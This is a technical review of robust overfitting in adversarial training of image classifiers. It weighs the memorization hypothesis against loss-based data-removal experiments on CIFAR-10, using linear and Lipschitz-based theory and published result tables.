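If attacks during training also made 7.3% of images invalid, about 3,600 CIFAR-10 training labels would no longer fit, roughly ten times the number of ordinary labeling errors. The share is probably lower in a typical run, because Bartoldson and colleagues attacked an unusually robust network, and in earlier work they cite, attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily. Training also uses a weaker attack than AutoAttack. Their paper shows only one example from a training attack, a horse that ten steps of PGD turned into something between a horse and a dog. But counting invalid images misses smaller changes, such as when most people still recognize a cat but are less certain.

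Training on labels that people would reject does not necessarily cause robust overfitting. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network proven to be at least 87% accurate on MNIST under any perturbation up to 0.4. On 100 digits that they had altered within this limit, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but human judgments only 63% of the time. Training had made the network insensitive to changes that matter to people, on test images as well as training images.

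Attacked test images also keep their original labels when robust test accuracy is measured. A network that predicts those labels is therefore scored as correct, even where people would label the attacked images differently. Implicit label noise can make the original labels harder to learn from attacked images and limit how accurate any network can be. For robust test accuracy to fall late in training, the network must also fit the training images in a way that doesn't carry over to the test images.

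## Why would fitting hard images reduce robustness on other images?

Xu and colleagues found that adding atypical images to CIFAR-100 training lowered robust accuracy on *typical* test images. A network could in principle memorize an unusual ostrich without changing how it classifies ships, so the memorization hypothesis is incomplete without a mechanism by which the damage spreads. According to Liu and colleagues, hard images turn a linear classifier's boundary in the wrong direction and make a nonlinear network's output change more steeply. Lee and colleagues argue that hard images make a network rely on patterns that help only with images it has already seen. Both groups support their accounts with theorems, but the theorems depend on assumptions that real training doesn't clearly meet.

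### The boundary of a linear classifier

Liu and colleagues start with a classifier that separates two classes by the sign of $w^\top x$. An attack of Euclidean size $\epsilon$ moves an image straight toward the boundary and reduces its distance by exactly $\epsilon$. If the training images remain separable under such attacks, adversarial training turns $w$ toward the maximum-margin direction, which keeps the boundary as far as possible from the closest training images. Moving a distant image farther away does not change this direction. The closest images have the highest loss, so in this sense only the hardest images determine the classifier.

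Standard training leads to the same boundary as adversarial training, but more slowly. The boundary is the same because the attack brings every image closer to it by the same amount. In *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved that after $T$ steps the remaining error in the boundary's direction shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{T}$ in adversarial training, but only like $1/\log T$ in standard training. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.1 takes 100 steps in adversarial training and about 22,000 in standard training. The hardest images could therefore control the boundary much earlier in adversarial training. For attacks that limit the change to each pixel value, Li, Fang and colleagues found that adversarial training converges to a different boundary, which depends on the attack.

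To calculate test error, Liu and colleagues assume that an image with label $y=\pm1$ has the form $x = y\,r\,\eta + z$. Here $\eta$ is the direction that truly separates the classes, $r$ is the strength of the class signal, and $z$ is random noise in each of $d$ pixel values. Images with a smaller $r$ are harder. They train on $n$ images that all have the same $r$ and test on a mixture in which a share $p_k$ of images has signal strength $r_k$. The error under attack is

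$$R(r,\epsilon)=\sum_k p_k\,\Phi\big(r_k\,g(r)-\epsilon\big)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$, and $g(r)$ is the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $\eta$. A test image lies $r_k\,g(r)$ from the boundary on average, and the attack takes away $\epsilon$ of that distance. The image ends up on the wrong side if its own noise covers the rest.

Training on easier images gives a higher $g$. When there are far more pixel values than images, $w$ is close to the sum of the training images, each multiplied by its label. This sum contains the true direction with strength $nr$ and noise of length about $\sqrt{nd}$, so $g(r)\approx r/\sqrt{r^2+d/n}$. Hard images add less signal but as much noise. Because this noise comes from particular training images, its presence in $w$ is a simple form of memorization.

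Suppose that all test images have $r_k=2$, and that training on hard images gives $g=0.6$ while training on easy ones gives $g=0.9$:

| Attack size ε | Error after training on hard images | Error after training on easy images | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.5% | 3.6% | 7.9 |
| 0.5 | 24.2% | 9.7% | 14.5 |
| 1.5 | 61.8% | 38.2% | 23.6 |
| 2.5 | 90.3% | 75.8% | 14.5 |

Liu and colleagues prove that the difference grows with $\epsilon$, but their proof requires $r_k\,g(r)>\epsilon$ for every group of test images. In the example, the difference stops growing at $\epsilon=1.5$, halfway between the two average distances of 1.2 and 1.8. They derive the requirement from the fact that the training images are separable, but separability doesn't guarantee it. With this much noise in so many dimensions, even randomly labeled training images are separable.

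### What the linear theory leaves out

The error formula doesn't depend on a few hard images determining the boundary. It requires $d$ to exceed about $10\,n\log n$, and under that condition all training images are probably equally far from the boundary. For images with 3,072 pixel values, as in CIFAR-10, the condition allows about 70 training images, but CIFAR-10 has 50,000.

The formula also compares $n$ hard images with $n$ easy ones, but ordinary training sets contain both. Adding one image with signal strength $r'$ to a mixed set adds $r'$ to the signal and lengthens the noise. When the signal is weak, this improves the learned direction if $r'$ is more than about half the average strength. So in this model, moderately hard images improve robustness, and only very hard ones reduce it.

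The model also does not produce a late decline in test accuracy under attack. If $w$ starts at zero, the first training step already points along the sum of the labeled images, which is nearly the final direction, so accuracy does not peak early and then fall.

Finally, $g$ doesn't depend on the budget used in training, so the gap in clean test accuracy between a classifier trained on easy images and a less accurate one trained on hard images should be the same at every training budget. In the subset experiments by Lee and colleagues, this gap was about 1 point with standard training and 42 points at 8/255. Their attacks limited the change to each pixel value, so the comparison isn't exact, but such a large increase in the gap suggests that adversarial training alters what a network learns from hard images. The linear theory describes only how much worse a given classifier's errors become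 under attack.

### Steeper outputs in nonlinear networks

For nonlinear networks, Liu and colleagues use the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that causes it. If the constant is $L$, an attack of Euclidean size $\epsilon$ can change the output by at most $L\epsilon$. A small constant therefore guarantees some robustness, but a network with a large constant may be fragile.

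Their theorem extends a result from *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021). Suppose labels are partly random, with variance $\sigma^2$ for a given image. A network whose squared error on the training set is below $\sigma^2$ must have fitted some of the randomness. When the input dimension $d$ is high, a function with a small Lipschitz constant $L$ is almost constant over most of the data, so its chance of matching $n$ partly random labels is roughly $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A network with $p$ parameters can represent about $e^p$ distinct functions, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, so one of them is likely to fit the labels only if $L$ is at least about $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

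Liu and colleagues add the attack. Let $C$ be the average squared error on the perturbed training images. Let $h$ be the smallest distance by which the attack can move the output both up and down on any training image, across all networks whose error is at most $C$. The attack moves the output away from the label, so the error on the clean images is lower than $C$ by at least $h^2$. With $\gamma=\sigma^2+h^2-C\ge 0$, the bound for a large network is roughly

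$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\gamma}{128}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{c\,p\,\log(4WJ/\gamma)}}$$

Here $c$ describes how widely the data spread, $W$ is the size of the parameter space, and $J$ limits how fast the output can change with the parameters.

As training lowers $C$, the bound rises. If the data consist of several groups, each has its own $\sigma^2$ and $C$, and the largest of their bounds applies. For example, suppose labels of $\pm1$ are randomly wrong 1% of the time in an easy group and 10% of the time in an equally large hard group, giving variances of 0.04 and 0.36. Early in training, when the errors are 0.02 and 0.8 respectively and $h$ is near zero, $\gamma$ is positive only for the easy group. Late in training, when the error is 0.01 in both groups, $\gamma$ is 0.03 for the easy group and 0.35 for the hard one, so the hard group now sets a bound more than ten times as high. This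 matches the order in which networks fit easy and hard images.

But difficulty in this theorem means *label randomness*. An unusual ostrich with an undisputed label has $\sigma^2=0$, however long the network takes to fit it. The attack term can't make $\gamma$ positive without label randomness. Outputs lie between −1 and 1, so if the attack can move an output by $h$ in both directions, the clean output must be at least $h$ short of its label. The attacked output is then at least $2h$ short, which gives $C\ge 4h^2$, and the theorem gives no result for the network. Most hard CIFAR-10 images seem to have acceptable labels, so the theorem covers few of them unless attacks create the randomness.

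The same inequality weakens the predicted effect of the perturbation budget. Because $h$ is a minimum over all networks with an error of at most $C$, it can't exceed half the square root of the lowest error among them. Large networks can fit perturbed training images almost perfectly, so $h$ is close to zero at every budget. A larger budget then affects the bound mainly by making $C$ fall more slowly, which *lowers* the bound at a given epoch.

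The bound is also very small. For 10,000 images with 3,072 pixel values each and a ResNet-18 with about 11 million parameters, it is below 0.013 even if $c=1$, the value for Gaussian data of roughly unit length. Any function that outputs −1 for one image and +1 for another at a distance of 2 already has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1. A low bound does not show that a model is robust. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, cites work on models that stay fragile no matter how many parameters they have.

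### Estimates of the Lipschitz constant

Liu and colleagues checked their theory on ResNet-18s trained with PGD-AT on the easiest 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, a random 10,000 or the hardest 10,000. Nobody can yet compute the exact Lipschitz constant of a network this large, so they estimated an upper bound instead:

| Training budget | Easy (×10⁴) | Random (×10⁴) | Hard (×10⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 per pixel value | 5.9 | 29.0 | 72.4 |
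| 4/255 per pixel value | 6.1 | 80.0 | 117.6 |
| 8/255 per pixel value | 14.5 | 93.6 | 567.2 |
| 0.50 Euclidean | 3.3 | 30.0 | 60.6 |
| 0.75 Euclidean | 3.7 | 31.3 | 80.1 |
| 1.00 Euclidean | 3.9 | 39.3 | 77.6 |

As predicted, the estimate is larger for the hard subset than for the easy one. The ratio between them grows with the per-pixel budget, from 12 at 2/255 to 39 at 8/255, but stays near 20 for the Euclidean budgets.

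These numbers only weakly support the theorem, because they are estimated upper bounds on the constant and the theorem gives a *lower* bound. The true constant lies between a proven minimum near zero and an estimated maximum that ranges from tens of thousands to several million. A higher maximum for the hard subset doesn't show that its true constant is higher. Liu and colleagues report small standard deviations over 20 runs, but those runs repeat the partly random estimation procedure, so the deviations don't measure how much separately trained networks would differ.

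When the model was trained on the whole dataset, the estimate was close to its value for easy images early on and close to its value for hard images late in training, as the theory predicts. However, the estimate also rose throughout training on the easy subset, where robust test accuracy doesn't decline late in training. A rising estimate therefore isn't enough to produce robust overfitting.

The Lipschitz constant also measures only how steep the network is at its steepest point in the input space. A network could be very steep around a few memorized images and nearly flat around an ordinary image of a ship. To explain errors on ordinary test images, the theory would need evidence that the network becomes steeper near those images.

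### Features that help only on training images

Lee and colleagues explain the loss of robustness in terms of the features a classifier uses. These include robust features, non-robust features, and a "memorization feature" that they propose. Non-robust features normally indicate the right class, but an attack can reverse them. On new images, the memorization feature behaves like a non-robust one.

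In their model, each feature is a number that varies randomly around an average, and an attack can shift it by $\epsilon$. After multiplying by the label, so that positive values favor the correct class, the averages are:

| Feature | Normal image | Hard image in training | New hard image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | η | 0 | 0 |
| Non-robust | βη | βη | βη |
| Memorization | 0 | η | βη |

The analysis assumes that $\beta\eta<\epsilon<\eta$. For example, if $\eta=2$, $\beta\eta=0.5$ and $\epsilon=1$, an attack lowers the robust feature from 2 to 1, which still favors the right class. The same attack lowers the non-robust features from 0.5 to −0.5, so they now favor the wrong class.

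Adversarial training of a linear classifier then gives the non-robust features no weight. If $n_N$ normal and $n_H$ hard images are in the training set, the other weights are

$$w_{\text{robust}}=\frac{n_N}{\sqrt{n_N^2+n_H^2}},\qquad w_{\text{mem}}=\frac{n_H}{\sqrt{n_N^2+n_H^2}}$$

With 45,000 normal and 5,000 hard images, the weights are 0.99 on the feature that works on new images and 0.11 on the feature that an attack can reverse. With 40,000 normal and 10,000 hard images, they are 0.97 and 0.24. Hard images thus shift weight from the first feature to the second.

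According to Lee and colleagues' Theorem 6, both clean and robust accuracy on new normal images fall as the number of hard training images grows. According to their Theorem 7, the same increase raises clean accuracy on new hard images but lowers robust accuracy on them. Together, the theorems would explain why removing hard images raises robust accuracy and slightly lowers clean accuracy. For overall clean accuracy to rise with the number of hard images, their analysis requires $n_H^3\le\beta n_N^3$, which holds easily if hard images are a small minority.

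The assumption already contains much of this conclusion. New hard images have no robust feature by definition, so no classifier in the model can recognize them reliably under attack. The memorization feature is also odd because its value depends on whether an image was in the training set, even though adding a photograph to that set doesn't change its pixels. All hard images share this feature, whereas memorization in Feldman's sense relies on something specific to each image.

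Lee and colleagues test the assumption with experiments on held-out hard images and on networks trained only on hard images. The results suggest that training on hard images does little to help a network recognize other hard images under attack. The experiments don't settle whether fitting hard images reduces robustness on normal ones, which is the claim of Theorem 6.

### Does Theorem 6 depend on a bias term?

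On a normal image, the memorization feature is 0 and the non-robust features have no weight, so the classifier's prediction is the sign of $w_{\text{robust}}\,x_0+b$, where $x_0$ is the robust feature and $b$ is a constant bias. If $b=0$, lowering $w_{\text{robust}}$ from 0.99 to 0.97 never changes the sign, so accuracy on normal images, clean or attacked, stays the same however many hard images are in the training set.

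The proof assumes $b\neq0$, but Lee and colleagues find the weights by solving a training problem with no bias term. The two classes are equally common and their distributions mirror each other, so there is no reason in the model for a nonzero bias. Even with a sizable bias of $b=0.5$, and with $\eta=2$ and $\epsilon=1$, adding 10,000 hard images to 40,000 normal ones lowers robust accuracy on normal images by less than 0.2 points, from 81.2%. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, removing only the 5,000 hardest images raised overall robust accuracy by 2.7 points.

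A small change to the model gives a larger effect without a bias. In the formula for robust accuracy on normal images, the attack changes the robust feature and leaves the memorization feature at 0. If the attacker can shift both by $\epsilon$, robust accuracy becomes

$$1-\Phi\left(\eta-\epsilon-\epsilon\,\frac{n_H}{n_N}\right)$$

With $\eta=2$ and $\epsilon=1$, this is 84.1% without hard images and 81.3% with one hard image for every nine normal ones. The attacker can add the memorized pattern to an image without it, and so has a second way to change the answer.

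However, if the training attack had the same freedom, the classifier would learn to ignore that pattern. Relying on the memorization feature helps with the hard images but exposes every image to attack. Adversarial training then gives the feature no weight unless hard images make up more than a fraction $\epsilon/\eta$ of the training set (half in this example). The linear model therefore predicts harm from a minority of hard images only if the training attack is weaker than the test attack.

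### Memorized noise that an attacker can reuse

Lee and Chung developed a nonlinear theory in which fitting hard images does reduce robustness on ordinary images. Each image consists of several patches, one with a signal for the class and the others with random noise unique to that image. Most images have a signal that the network can learn, but a few have a different signal that it can't detect. A two-layer network learns the common signal first, after which the learnable images hardly affect training. The unlearnable images still have a high loss, and since the network can't use their signal, it fits their noise.

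If all training images are learnable, robust error on new learnable images approaches zero. If even a handful are unlearnable, the error stays at about one half or higher, although the network has learned the common signal. This happens because an attacker can overpower the signal in any image by adding the memorized noise pattern, even if the image has nothing in common with the memorized ones. The network memorizes this noise only after it has learned the signal, which is consistent with robust accuracy declining late in training.

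The theory has a similar mismatch between training and testing. Attacks during training can change only the patch with the signal, while attacks on test images can change every patch, so the network never trains against the kind of attack that defeats it. Lee and Chung also design the network so that it cannot detect the second signal, and they require the number of pixel values in each image to be at least about the square of the number of training images. For 50,000 training images that is 2.5 billion, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072.

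Lee and Chung trained ResNet-18s with PGD-AT on CIFAR-10 images that networks of this type reliably learn, then replaced up to 20% of them with images that such networks consistently fail to learn. The drop in robust accuracy late in training grew with the share of replaced images. Because the training set stayed the same size, a lack of data can't explain this result. The result supports the prediction that unlearnable images cause harm, but it doesn't show that the network fits them through noise.

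*On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023) suggests that networks may memorize ordinary images as well as hard ones, because memorizing can take far fewer parameters than learning a robust rule. It proves that a network needs relatively few extra parameters, roughly the number of training images times the number of input dimensions, to memorize separated training points robustly. A classifier that is robust on new data can require exponentially many. The paper also proves that adversarial training leads a two-layer convolutional network to this kind of memorization on one type of structured data.

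### Predictions about the perturbation budget

Both main theories predict more harm at larger budgets. In Liu and colleagues' theory, attacks widen the difference between classifiers trained on easy images and those trained on hard images, and a network must be steeper to fit stronger attacks equally well. In Lee and colleagues' theory, a larger budget makes more images hard. In a later version of their model, the strength of the robust feature varies by image, and an image becomes hard once $\epsilon$ reaches that strength.

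The data only partly support these predictions. Lee and colleagues found that removing the hardest tenth of CIFAR-10 in PGD-AT raised robust accuracy by about 0.8 points at 8/255 and 0.7 at 4/255, but lowered it by 0.3 at 2/255. This fits their prediction, although the changes are small. In their subset experiments, training on easy images gave higher robust accuracy than training on hard ones, by 39 points at 2/255, 42 at 4/255 and 31 at 8/255. Liu and colleagues' corollary predicts that this gap grows steadily with perturbation size. The network trained on hard images was already near chance at 4/255, so its accuracy could fall little further, while the accuracy of the one trained on easy images kept falling.

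Larger budgets also make memorization harder. For ResNet-50s trained with Euclidean budgets of 0, 0.25 and 1, Sanyal and colleagues reported clean training accuracies of 99.98%, 97.23% and 86.03%. The gap between clean training and test accuracy stayed between 4 and 5 points. A stronger attack may therefore increase the harm from each memorized image while reducing the number of images memorized. Liu and colleagues' nonlinear bound applies only after a network has fitted its training data, and Lee and colleagues assume that training reaches the best possible weights. Neither theory can predict the budget at which robust overfitting peaks, which was about 10/255 in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

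## Do low-loss or high-loss examples cause the decline?

According to the memorization hypothesis, hard images, which have high losses for most of training, cause robust overfitting. Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion by removing training data according to its loss. Robust test accuracy still fell late in training when they removed large-loss data, but not when they removed small-loss data. They contrast this with the view of Dong and colleagues that memorizing high-loss images causes the decline.

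The two views may be compatible, because a hard image keeps its high loss only until the network fits it.

### Removing training data by loss

Yu and colleagues first trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with perturbation budgets from 0 to 10/255. At small budgets, there was no robust overfitting, and most of the training data had small losses. Robust overfitting appeared at large budgets, where considerable shares of the data had small losses and considerable shares had large ones. The high-loss examples might be the cause, since they were mostly missing from the runs without overfitting. The low-loss examples could also be the cause, since a strong attack should have produced large losses on them.

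Yu and colleagues then removed one group at a time, at a budget of 8/255. They removed large-loss data at around epoch 100, just before the decline, to keep training stable. They removed small-loss data from the start. They tried several loss ranges for each group, and file names in their published code suggest that one small-loss range was 0 to 1.5. The results were similar on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, under an ℓ2 budget, and with a WideResNet.

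The difference in timing is an unlikely explanation. Skipping small-loss data for 100 epochs does change the network before the learning rate drops. But in *Understanding Robust Overfitting from the Feature Generalization Perspective*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2023) removed data with losses below 1.7 at epoch 100 instead, and the decline was still much milder than usual. This isn't an independent replication, because four of the five authors also worked on the first paper.

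The 2022 paper describes removing small-loss data as a special case of a training method that checks each image's loss in every batch, so the removal seems to be temporary. Under this rule, the network skips an image while its loss is below the threshold and trains on it again if the loss rises. This puts a rough floor under the loss of every image, so the network can't become very confident about any of them. Any explanation in which the network must fit its training data before robust overfitting occurs predicts that such a floor would prevent it.

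### How small is a small loss?

The cross-entropy loss of an image is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to its label. At a threshold of 1.5, this probability is only

$$p = e^{-1.5} \approx 0.22$$

The network may misclassify such an image, since another class can have a probability of up to 78%. The follow-up's threshold of 1.7 corresponds to a probability of 18% for the correct class. For CIFAR-100, Yu and colleagues set the threshold of their training method at 4.0, which corresponds to 1.8%, compared with 1% for an even guess over a hundred classes.

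So small-loss data aren't necessarily easy. Late in training, they include nearly every image the network has fitted, along with some it still gets wrong.

### Hard images that the network has just fitted

Yu and colleagues also split the small-loss data into two groups. The "original" images already had small losses before the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, while the "transformed" images had larger losses at that point and moved into the small-loss range afterwards. They removed each group separately and found that the decline came mainly from the transformed data.

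These transformed images may be the hard images at the moment the network memorizes them. In the made-up training set from the discussion of difficulty, for example, the two hardest images, the blurred cat and the truck labeled "ship", still had losses of 1.8 and 3.2 at the third epoch. By the fourth, both losses were well below 1.5, so a filter on the current loss would treat the two images as small-loss data. If the learning rate dropped after the third epoch, these two images would be transformed and the other three original.

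Real training curves are consistent with this explanation, since Liu and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both saw networks fit the hardest images late in training. But nobody in these studies checked whether the transformed images are the same ones that rank as hard by average loss. Most of the transformed images could be of medium difficulty, because the hardest images may stay above the threshold for longer.

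The best support comes from an experiment that sorted images by their history *before* the learning rate dropped. Ge, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training*, trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with TRADES. For each image they kept a running average of the probability that the network gave to the correct class under attack:

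$$c_i^{t} = \alpha\, c_i^{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\, p_y(x'_i)$$

Here $t$ is the epoch, $x'_i$ is the perturbed image, and $\alpha$ determines how slowly the average changes. Just before the learning rate dropped at epoch 50, they selected the 30% of images with the lowest averages and the 30% with the highest. After the drop, they changed how much weight the TRADES loss gave to fitting the labels of one group and kept the weight the same for the other images.

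Raising this weight from 1 to 1.5 on the hardest 30% caused severe robust overfitting. Lowering it to 0.5 reduced the overfitting but also caused a large drop in clean accuracy. The same changes on the easiest 30% made much less difference. The reconciliation predicts this, since the easy group should consist mostly of original small-loss data and the hard group should supply much of the transformed data. However, the network had already fitted the easy images well by epoch 50, so they had little effect on its updates and a 50% change in their weight couldn't make much difference.

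### Why didn't removing large-loss data help?

The reconciliation explains the other half of the experiment less well. At epoch 100, most hard images should still have large losses. If fitting them causes the decline, removing the large-loss data at that point should prevent it, but Yu and colleagues found that it didn't.

This result is also hard to reconcile with their own finding about transformed data. If they had permanently removed every image with a loss above 1.5 at epoch 100, none of the remaining images could have moved into the small-loss range from above. Almost no transformed data would then have been left to cause a decline.

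The ranges they removed may have started well above 1.5. Many moderately hard images would then have stayed in the training set, and in Liu and colleagues' curves the network seems to fit many of these late in training too. Another possibility is that the large-loss filter also rechecked losses in every batch. Training crops and flips each image at random, so its loss varies from one epoch to the next. An image whose loss is usually above the cutoff could occasionally fall below it, contribute to an update, and be easier to fit the next time.

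Other experiments that filtered out difficult data did reduce the decline. Dong and colleagues adapted co-teaching, a method for noisy labels in which two networks train together and each selects the other's training data, normally the images with the smallest losses. With their version, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack fell by 1.11 points from the best checkpoint to the last (49.60% to 48.49%), compared with 5.90 points for PGD-AT. Lee and colleagues also avoided the decline on their 20,000-image training set by dropping the hard images at epoch 100.

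Both methods differ from a simple cutoff on the network's own current loss. In co-teaching, each network selects the other's training images, so a network can't keep an image in its own training data just by memorizing it. Lee and colleagues used an image's record over many epochs, which is less sensitive to chance than its loss at one moment. These differences might explain the conflicting results, but no one has tested them against each other.

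### Is the attack too weak?

Yu and colleagues explain the harm from transformed data without referring to memorization. They argue that as the network becomes more robust, attacks on some images become too weak for it to learn anything useful, and that training on these images eventually lowers robustness.

During the decline, though, the network becomes more robust only on its training images. Attacks on these images become weak because the network has fitted the images. This explanation and the memorization hypothesis therefore both start with the network fitting its training images, but they differ on why this is harmful.

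In the 2023 follow-up, Yu and colleagues tested the idea by giving small-loss images their own attack budget, which they varied from 0 to 24/255. Larger budgets reduced robust overfitting, which almost disappeared above about 16/255. In the version they chose for their main comparison, AutoAttack accuracy fell from 49.37% to 45.97%, compared with 48.09% to 42.01% under PGD-AT. But a stronger attack also makes an image harder to fit, so the memorization hypothesis predicts the same improvement.

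They also kept the small-loss images but stopped attacking them. Robust overfitting remained severe, so they concluded that the clean images cause it, rather than the perturbations. A simpler explanation is that a network gets far less adversarial training when it sees most of its training images without an attack, and would probably lose robustness for that reason alone.

Between epochs 50 and 100 of a third experiment, they shifted the clean training images in the opposite direction to an attack, then attacked the shifted images as usual. Larger shifts lowered robust test accuracy more, and a gradually growing shift produced a curve that resembled robust overfitting. The shift presumably cancels part of the attack that follows. This is good evidence that weakening the attack on all images harms robustness, but not that weak attacks on small-loss images cause the decline in ordinary training.

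### Keeping the loss above a minimum

Deleting small-loss data wastes images, so in 2022 Yu and colleagues proposed a method that keeps them and raises their loss. Minimum loss constrained adversarial training (MLCAT) attacks each batch as usual, then compares each image's loss $\ell_i$ with a minimum $\ell_{\min}$. It leaves losses above the minimum unchanged and replaces the others with an adjusted loss, which Yu and colleagues compute in two ways.

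Their first version, loss scaling, multiplies the loss up to the minimum:

$$\ell_i^{S} = \frac{\ell_{\min}}{\ell_i}\cdot \ell_i = \ell_{\min}$$

If the fraction changed with the network's parameters, the adjusted loss would be constant and the image would have no effect on training. The fraction therefore has to act as a fixed multiplier on the gradient. Yu and colleagues compare this to a larger learning rate for small-loss images and argue that it prevents the network from fitting them.

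That is doubtful, because loss scaling pushes hardest toward the labels that the network already fits best. With cross-entropy, an image normally pushes up the output for its label with a strength of $1-p$, which shrinks as the fit improves. At $p=0.9$, the loss is 0.105 and the normal push is 0.1, but scaling with $\ell_{\min}=1.5$ raises the push to about 1.4. At the threshold, where $p=0.22$, the push is only 0.78.

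The second version, weight perturbation, changes the network instead. It finds the direction in which a change to the parameters $w$ would raise the total loss of the small-loss images fastest:

$$v = \nabla_w \sum_i \mathbb{1}(\ell_i \le \ell_{\min})\,\ell_i$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for small-loss images and 0 for the others. After rescaling $v$ to a set fraction of the size of $w$, MLCAT computes the loss of the small-loss images at $w+v$. To lower that loss, the network has to fit these images even when its parameters change slightly. Some images may still have an adjusted loss below the minimum.

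The table gives CIFAR-10 results for a PreAct ResNet-18 at 8/255. It includes adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), an older method that perturbs the parameters to raise the loss on *all* images in the batch.

| Method | PGD-20, best | PGD-20, final | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, final | AutoAttack gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 52.29% | 44.43% | 47.99% | 42.08% | 5.91 |
| MLCAT, loss scaling | 56.90% | 56.87% | 28.12% | 26.93% | 1.19 |
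| MLCAT, weight perturbation | 58.48% | 57.65% | 50.70% | 50.32% | 0.38 |
| AWP | 55.54% | 54.64% | 49.94% | 49.69% | 0.25 |

Loss scaling performs very well under PGD-20 but poorly under AutoAttack. The gap is even larger for a WideResNet on SVHN, whose best robust accuracy was 78.96% under PGD-20 and 34.66% under AutoAttack. Yu and colleagues knew that scaled losses make a network sensitive to attacks that rescale its outputs, and say they included this version only to verify the cause of robust overfitting. It can't verify the cause very well, because a network with 28% robust accuracy has less robustness to lose.

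Weight perturbation nearly closes the gap under AutoAttack, improves the best checkpoint by 2.7 points, and ends with the same clean accuracy as PGD-AT. But AWP leaves an equally small gap without separating small-loss from large-loss data, so the success of weight perturbation is weak evidence about which images cause the decline.

As Yu and colleagues raised the threshold $\ell_{\min}$ from 0 to 3, the gap shrank, but robust accuracy peaked near 1.5 and training sometimes collapsed at higher values. When they reversed both versions to make small losses even smaller, robust overfitting continued and robustness got worse. Reversed loss scaling gives small-loss images less weight than usual, but not zero, so the network can still fit them over time. How closely the network eventually fits these images seems to matter more than how much weight they have.

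### Sudden confidence and the AutoAttack problem

A later paper from an overlapping group, *On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting* (Lin, Han and colleagues, 2023), reports the same split between original and transformed data in ordinary training. When the group trained a network on clean CIFAR-10 images, the share of training images with losses below 0.2 suddenly rose by 20% shortly after the learning rate dropped at epoch 150. Removing all these high-confidence images from then on reduced the gap between training and test accuracy from 4.84 to 4.63 points. Removing only the transformed ones reduced it to 4.42, while removing only the original ones increased it to 5.57. The differences are small, and the 4.63 figure varied by 0.19 between runs.

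Lin and colleagues call this behavior over-memorization. The network suddenly becomes confident about certain images and stays confident after they are removed from the training set. When Lin and colleagues removed all the high-confidence images, the average loss of the transformed ones rose by only about 0.01, much less than that of the original ones. This counts against the idea that transformed images are hard ones that the network stores individually, because one would expect a network to forget an isolated, unusual image sooner than a typical one, which it can keep relearning from similar images. However, this result comes from clean training and may not hold in adversarial training.

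In adversarial training, the network also became confident about many images when robust overfitting began, including their clean versions, which PGD-AT never trains on. The images with the lowest clean losses and those with the lowest perturbed losses overlapped by about 90%. Lin and colleagues therefore used the clean loss to decide which images to remove after epoch 100, with a threshold of 1.5 for CIFAR-10.

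Under PGD-20, removal worked much as Yu and colleagues had found. Under AutoAttack, it made the decline worse:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | PGD-20, best | PGD-20, final | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 52.33% | 45.16% | 48.02% | 42.70% |
| PGD-AT with high-confidence images removed | 55.48% | 52.52% | 42.87% | 32.90% |

The best-to-last gap fell from 7.2 to 3.0 points under PGD-20 but rose from 5.3 to 10.0 under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, the AutoAttack gap shrank from 5.4 to 2.8 points, but the final network was still less robust than the baseline. Higher thresholds improved accuracy under PGD but made the network more vulnerable to AutoAttack.

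This weakens the central claim that robust overfitting disappears without small-loss data. The evidence for it is a set of training curves, with no AutoAttack results for the networks trained on the reduced data. Lin and colleagues' filter removes more images at the same threshold, because an image's clean loss is normally lower than its loss under attack. The images that remain after epoch 100 are mostly difficult for the network even without an attack. The memorization hypothesis would predict a large loss of robustness after training on these images, although the network never got to fit them with much confidence.

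Lin and colleagues suggest that removing high-confidence images discards useful information. They instead keep these images and randomly alter them, for example by changing the color or rotating them, until the loss rises above the threshold or the limit on attempts is reached. With one set of alterations, AutoAttack accuracy fell only from 48.41% to 46.62%. When they applied the same kind of alterations to all images regardless of loss, it fell from 48.39% to 44.27%. In this comparison, targeting the images that the network had already fitted helped under a strong test.

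### An experiment that could decide

The easiest test of the reconciliation would be to list the images transformed in one run and look up their difficulty in another, using only losses from before the learning rate dropped. If few of them came from the harder part of the training set, the reconciliation would be wrong. A large overlap wouldn't be enough to confirm it, because transformed images had losses above the threshold by definition.

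A stronger test would permanently delete a fixed list of images at epoch 100 and train on the rest without any loss filter. One network would lose the hard images that became transformed in earlier runs, a second would lose the same number of images that already had small losses, and a third would lose the same number of random images. If the memorization hypothesis is right, the first network should decline much less under AutoAttack than the other two. If weak attacks on fitted images are the problem, it should decline about as much as the others, because it would fit the remaining images just as closely.

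## Does removing hard examples stop the decline?

Removing enough hard images from the training set stops the decline in robust accuracy, at least for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Early stopping also avoids the decline, without removing any images, so removal has a practical advantage only if it raises robust accuracy at the best checkpoint, not just the last one.

### How many images have to go?

In their study of data quality, Dong, Liu and Shang removed increasing shares of the training set, either at random or starting with the hardest images, and trained a new network on what remained. They ranked the images by accuracy under attack, averaged over ten training runs. On CIFAR-10, the decline in accuracy under AutoAttack disappeared once they removed about the hardest 30% of images for PGD-AT and about the hardest 50% for TRADES. Removing fewer hard images made the decline milder. When they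 removed images at random, the decline remained clear at every training set size.

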